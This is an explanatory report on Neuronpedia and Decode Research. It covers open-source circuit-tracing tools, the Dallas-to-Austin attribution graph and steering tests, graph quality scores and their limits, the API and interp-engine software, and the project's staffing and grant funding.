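Ameisen and colleagues studied Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't download. On 29 May 2025, the company released open-source tools for making the same kind of graph on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the Anthropic Fellows program, and the web version to Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored Hanna and Piotrowski. At Decode Research, Lin led the work on Neuronpedia and Curt Tigges was science lead. The first Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope.

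*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Much of the difficulty is memory, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps large parts of them on disk and loads them only when needed.

The Neuronpedia version requires no code. A user types a prompt and gets a graph within seconds, with each feature's label and dashboard attached to its node. By mid-June, users had made almost 5,000 graphs, according to Lin. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods or models. At first the site could generate graphs only for Gemma 2 2B. It added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, initially for prompts of up to 64 tokens, and Gemma 3 in January 2026. For Gemma 2 2B, users can switch between Gemma Scope's per-layer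 transcoders and the Fellows' cross-layer ones to see how much the graph depends on the choice of transcoder.

### The Dallas example

The standard demonstration uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The prompt never mentions Texas, but the graph contains a group of Texas features between the two cities, which suggests the two-step route.

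In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) tested this by steering from the graph page. Suppressing the "capital" features changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" features changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature, which wasn't in the graph, produced "Sacramento".

Suppressing the "capital" features makes the model answer with the right state instead of its capital, and suppressing the "Texas" features makes it answer with the wrong state capital. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, suppressing the "Texas" features should have made little difference.

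In a similar test, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their values on a matching prompt about Oakland. Their chart, labeled with a slightly reworded prompt, shows "Austin" falling from 44.1% to 8.7% and "Sacramento" rising to 30.3%.

Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof, which seems right. The tests show that the Texas features can change the answer, but those features may not account for all of it, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin could exist alongside the longer route. The changes were also large. The model never produces a feature at −4 times its normal activation by itself, so some of the effect might come from the size of the change. The proposed circuit implies that the model will name a capital other than Austin when "Texas" is missing, but not that it will name Albany.

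Ameisen and colleagues tested more broadly whether graphs predict the effects of changing a feature. On their 18-layer model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. When they made the same changes in the original model and its frozen stand-in, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses but are less reliable for effects many layers away.

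### Replacement and completeness scores

Since autumn 2025, Neuronpedia has shown two scores for each graph that measure how much of it depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

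Suppose a graph has one feature, and the output gets 80% of its input from that feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. The completeness score is higher because a partly explained path still adds to it.

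Birardi reports a replacement score of 0.72 and a completeness score of 0.90 for one version of the Dallas graph. The scores fell to 0.57 and 0.83 for the subgraph his method selected, because Neuronpedia counts every feature left out of a subgraph as an error node. The scores also depend on the type of transcoder. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders raised replacement from 0.37 to 0.61, but completeness only from 0.78 to 0.80.

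A high score means that features carry most of the influence in the graph, but the model may still compute its answer differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), whose second author also co-wrote the library, gives a reason for caution. It examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. In the last third of a model's layers, such features made up at least 40% of the graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. The remaining features varied more between training runs, so they are less likely to correspond to something fixed in the model.

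They also built replacement models from only the most active neurons, plus a small trained correction. These matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. But graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Gemma Scope transcoders, so a replacement can score higher even when it predicts the model's behavior less well.

### What the graphs leave out

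Anthropic's announcement says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps, and sometimes the missing part is the important one. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where the model answers because something switched a feature off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognizing a famous name suppresses features for "can't answer".

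Each graph also covers a single prompt. The Dallas graph doesn't establish that the model handles Oakland the same way, and Hanna and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of a task. Features may not carry over from one prompt to another, either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Birardi found that about 64% of features carried over when he swapped one entity for another in otherwise identical prompts. The overlap was 80% to 92% in early layers but at most about 50% in late ones.

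Frozen attention causes a different problem. A model completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that followed. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, a graph can show that the model answered "B" because of a feature on option B without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

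In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that address this from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, which calls its approach Complete Replacement Models. Transcoders still replace the MLP layers, and a second set of sparse features replaces attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduced these attention features, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). A model's attention heads often mix several jobs, and Lorsa is meant to separate them into parts that make sense individually.

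On the graph page, attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle shows its QK tracing results. QK refers to queries and keys, which are matched to determine how much attention each token gets. The results list the features that contributed most to the match, singly and in pairs (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). In the "Aunt Sally" case, a useful pair would be a feature for "Aunt" on the current token and one for "the previous word was Aunt" on "Sally".

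Ameisen and colleagues had considered attributing attention to pairs of features, but warned that the number of pairs grows quickly. Two tokens with 100 active features each produce 10,000 pairs. Listing only the top contributors keeps the display readable but can miss a match that depends on many small contributions. Neuronpedia launched these graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and included a new version of the Dallas graph with attention features.

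## Shared infrastructure, Decode Research and funding

When Lin and Bloom moved the site to SAEs in early 2024, they compared their plan to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists rely on. Researchers were producing large amounts of data about model internals, and a common database would let them share it. To support this, the site had to be usable by programs as well as by people with browsers.

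### The API and the open code

An API (application programming interface) lets a program request data without anyone opening a web page. Neuronpedia says it released the world's first interpretability API in March 2024. Goodfire later called its service, Ember, the first hosted API of this kind "with inference support for generative models like Llama 3.3 70B". Neuronpedia didn't host that model until November 2025, so the two claims may be about slightly different things.

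When the API was new, users could get the data behind a feature's page by adding a few characters to the page's address. Lin asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send them the data instead. The API now covers all of the site's functions, including steering, search and graph generation.

On 31 March 2025, Lin released the site's code, after pausing most major changes for two months to clean it up. The release also contained more than four terabytes of data, including over three billion recorded activations. The code and data both have an MIT license, according to Decode, so anyone can copy, change or sell them with few conditions.

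Researchers can therefore run their own copy of Neuronpedia, public or private, with their own model and features. They can also replace individual parts. For example, they could keep the website but replace the server that runs the models with another that uses the same request format. A lab with an unreleased model could get dashboards, search and steering without sending anything to Neuronpedia.

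Researchers can also contribute data to Neuronpedia. In Lin's example, a researcher who invents a "Sparse PuppyEncoder" exports its activations and labels, Neuronpedia adds them to the public store, and anyone can import them into their own copy. The site's catalogue already includes SAEs from OpenAI, Alibaba, EleutherAI, Apollo Research and OpenMOSS. By mid-April 2026, the code had 794 stars (bookmarks) and 98 forks (copies made for modification) on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. Neither number measures how many people run a copy.

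### interp-engine

Live testing, steering and graphs all depend on reading or changing numbers inside a running model. Software for serving chatbots gives little access to those numbers. Research libraries give more but tend to be slower. In January 2026, the site was using one such library, nnsight, for several models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

At the end of August 2026, it released its own software, interp-engine, which builds on vLLM, a fast program for serving models. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard "hook points", places where a user can read or change an activation. Standard vLLM offers this only for the residual stream. The hook points are the same for every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a researcher can compare two models at the same point without writing special code for each.

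Lin compares the speed of interp-engine with that of Transformers, the standard Hugging Face library for running open models, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. He reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput, or work finished per second. He also reports a demonstration in which both programs ran the Jacobian lens, a method described below, and interp-engine produced the same output about seven times faster. Servers usually raise throughput by handling many requests together, which may explain why the throughput figure is so much larger.

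Transformers is easy to beat on speed because its developers didn't design it mainly for that. A comparison with plain vLLM would show how much the added access slows vLLM down, but Lin's only statement on this is that interp-engine runs at "near-production speeds". Many researchers use Transformers, though, so the gain is real for them.

Accuracy matters at least as much, since users can't tell that an activation is wrong just by looking at it. Lin reports checking the outputs for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability software, and finding several errors in the other software. Neuronpedia plans to use the extra speed to host larger models, accept longer texts and raise its usage limits.

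### HeadVis and the Jacobian lens

Two releases from the summer of 2026 show how a new method reaches the public through the site. Anthropic's HeadVis tool shows which earlier tokens an attention head (one unit of a model's attention) attends to from each token in a text. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

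The site ranks heads by precomputed measures to help users find the interesting ones among so many heads. Lin and Chanin used this ranking to find an induction head among the 192 heads of a small Qwen model. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. In a text that repeated the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", the head attended from each part of the name to what had followed that part the previous time.

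The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July, lists the concepts a model seems to be holding internally, including ones it doesn't write. When Neuronpedia asked a Qwen model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" was at the top of the lens's list.

Each model needs its own lens, and fitting one takes a separate job on a graphics processor. Within days of the launch, Neuronpedia had added ten more models to its interface and was offering ready-made lenses for 36 models. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a LessWrong discussion of the method, someone planning to fit lenses for their team's models hoped to get them onto Neuronpedia or a similar site and was told, "Neuronpedia already did this!" An independent app, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, uses Neuronpedia's lenses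 so its users don't have to fit their own.

### Who uses it

In June 2025, Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. This is a poor measure of the number of researchers, because one script can make thousands of calls. By then, users had also made almost 5,000 graphs with a tool that was only about two weeks old. That is better evidence of interest, though many of those users were probably just trying it out.

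Some research depends on Neuronpedia. In August 2025, the site published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint paper by Lindsey, Ameisen and 16 colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. The paper describes how four teams divided up the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Lin argues that one team would have found this burdensome and surely taken longer.

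Other studies have used the site's data or tools. AxBench took its concepts from the site's labels, and Birardi scored his simplified graphs there. Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, built a tool that loads graphs in Neuronpedia's format and applies network motif analysis, a systems biology technique for finding small, recurring patterns of connections. Lin and colleagues think automated research agents are unlikely to borrow from other fields in this way.

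Sharing data also means sharing its mistakes. Any study that takes labels from the site, as AxBench did, takes the wrong ones too.

### One SAE, two hosts

It helps to have more than one possible host for an SAE, as the one Goodfire trained on Llama 3.3 70B shows. Goodfire trained it in 2024 and offered it through a demo and the Ember API. It later released the SAE's files, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes. Neuronpedia used them to add dashboards, labels and API access in November 2025, and enabled steering later that month.

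In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* saying that it no longer supported its SAE demo and API. Neuronpedia's home page still listed the SAE in November.

If Goodfire had kept the files private, researchers who relied on the API would have had no alternative. Neuronpedia could also shut down, especially since it depends on grants. But its code and data are public, so someone else could keep it running if they could pay for the servers.

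### Limits

The API has default limits so that no single user can overwhelm it. Researchers can email to request a higher limit for a set period, free of charge. Large models have had tighter limits. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, a batch request could include at most four prompts of 256 tokens each. Anyone who needs activations for millions of tokens is better off downloading the data or running their own copy.

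Neuronpedia can only run models whose weights are available. It displays the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but visitors can't make new ones for that model. Researchers also can't use the site to check whether a finding about an open model holds for the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Some releases come out before anyone has checked them thoroughly. In April 2026, Neuronpedia and OpenAI released a visualizer for a small model of Python code, which OpenAI had trained with few active connections to make it easier to understand. According to the announcement, the work had "not yet been fully validated" and called for caution before being used for research. That warning is in the blog post, which people who get the labels through the API may never read.

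The engineering team is also small. Lin said he opened the code partly because joint projects were "bottlenecked on our engineering resources". Outside programmers could now write the parts they needed, but someone still had to review their work, and by June 2025 Lin was apologizing for a backlog. AI may help. Lin encouraged contributors to use coding agents, and interp-engine was built with what he calls "carefully directed and validated AI assistance".

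### Decode Research and SAELens

Neuronpedia belongs to Decode Research, a small nonprofit project in San Francisco. Ashgro Inc, a charity that hosts several such projects, receives grants on Decode's behalf. Decode's founding date is unclear. Lin and Bloom announced their collaboration in early 2024 under Neuronpedia's name alone, and Decode Research had received a grant recommendation under its own name by the end of that year.

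At the time of the announcement, Lin worked full-time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom helped with overall direction and product management. A later Manifund application for computing funds, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, listed Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin as the team. The September 2025 version of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists Bloom under Decode Research, though affiliations on papers can be out of date.

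Tigges, the science lead in May 2025, later left. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, the funder was sad to lose "the main one with a research background" and hoped that David Chanin would fill the gap. Chanin had worked with Bloom on the 2024 paper about feature absorption. By January 2026, he was actively developing SAELens, Decode's library for training and using SAEs. Neuronpedia relies heavily on this library.

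In April 2026, Chanin added a benchmark for testing SAEs, SynthSAEBench-16k, to SAELens. It generates artificial activations from 16,000 known features, so researchers can measure how well an SAE recovers them. They can't do this with a real model because nobody has a list of its true features. The artificial features only imitate real ones, so an SAE could do well on the benchmark and still do badly on a language model.

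Chanin has also trained many of the site's newer SAEs, including ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The cloud company Modal donated the computing power for two of the Qwen SAEs.

### Who has paid for it

Lin had a working site before he asked for money. In 2023, Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, gave him $2,500 for work already done. Chen thought the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. In the comments on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen praised the site but wasn't sure it would help with AI safety. He later called the $2,500 one of his "most prescient grants".

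A three-month grant from an effective altruism fund followed. Lin said he would therefore reduce his Manifund request by $25,000, which suggests the grant was about that size.

By 9 February 2024, the money had run out and Lin was paying the bills himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design and support. He estimated that another year would cost $250,000, made up of about $90,000 in taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and his living costs.

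The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, then funded Neuronpedia for a year. Lin and Bloom announced the grant but not the amount. It may have been well below $250,000, since the fund's grants were mostly small. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund made 141 grants totaling $5.4 million over those 11 months, an average of about $38,000.

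The clearest public record of funding, from later in 2024, is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which lists $133,000 in general support for Decode Research from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. That is about half of what Lin had wanted for a year when he was working alone. Decode doesn't appear among the fund's recommendations for 2025 or 2026.

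Two more grants came through Manifund. The first paid for Gemma Scope dashboards and labels. Decode planned to make 40 million of these and had already made about a fifth. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. The second grant funded Chanin's work in full.

By March 2025, Lin had also thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). The November 2026 home page adds Anthropic and the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy to the list of supporters, but gives no amounts or dates for any supporter.

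Anthropic is both a funder and the main supplier of new methods. Five of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page in November 2026 came from Anthropic or its Fellows program. Lin has praised Anthropic for spending "significant time" helping Decode and other organizations implement its work.

It is hard to judge how much Neuronpedia depends on Anthropic without knowing how much Anthropic gives. With so few engineers, work on one company's methods leaves less time for others, even if nobody intends favoritism. Two of the other featured releases are from Google DeepMind, where there is a similar overlap. Nanda's team made Gemma Scope, and Nanda supported the grant for its dashboards. When Chen asked for more detail in that grant application, Lin said he had kept it short partly because he worried that Google DeepMind might not want some things revealed. He then added the details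 because the project was already public.
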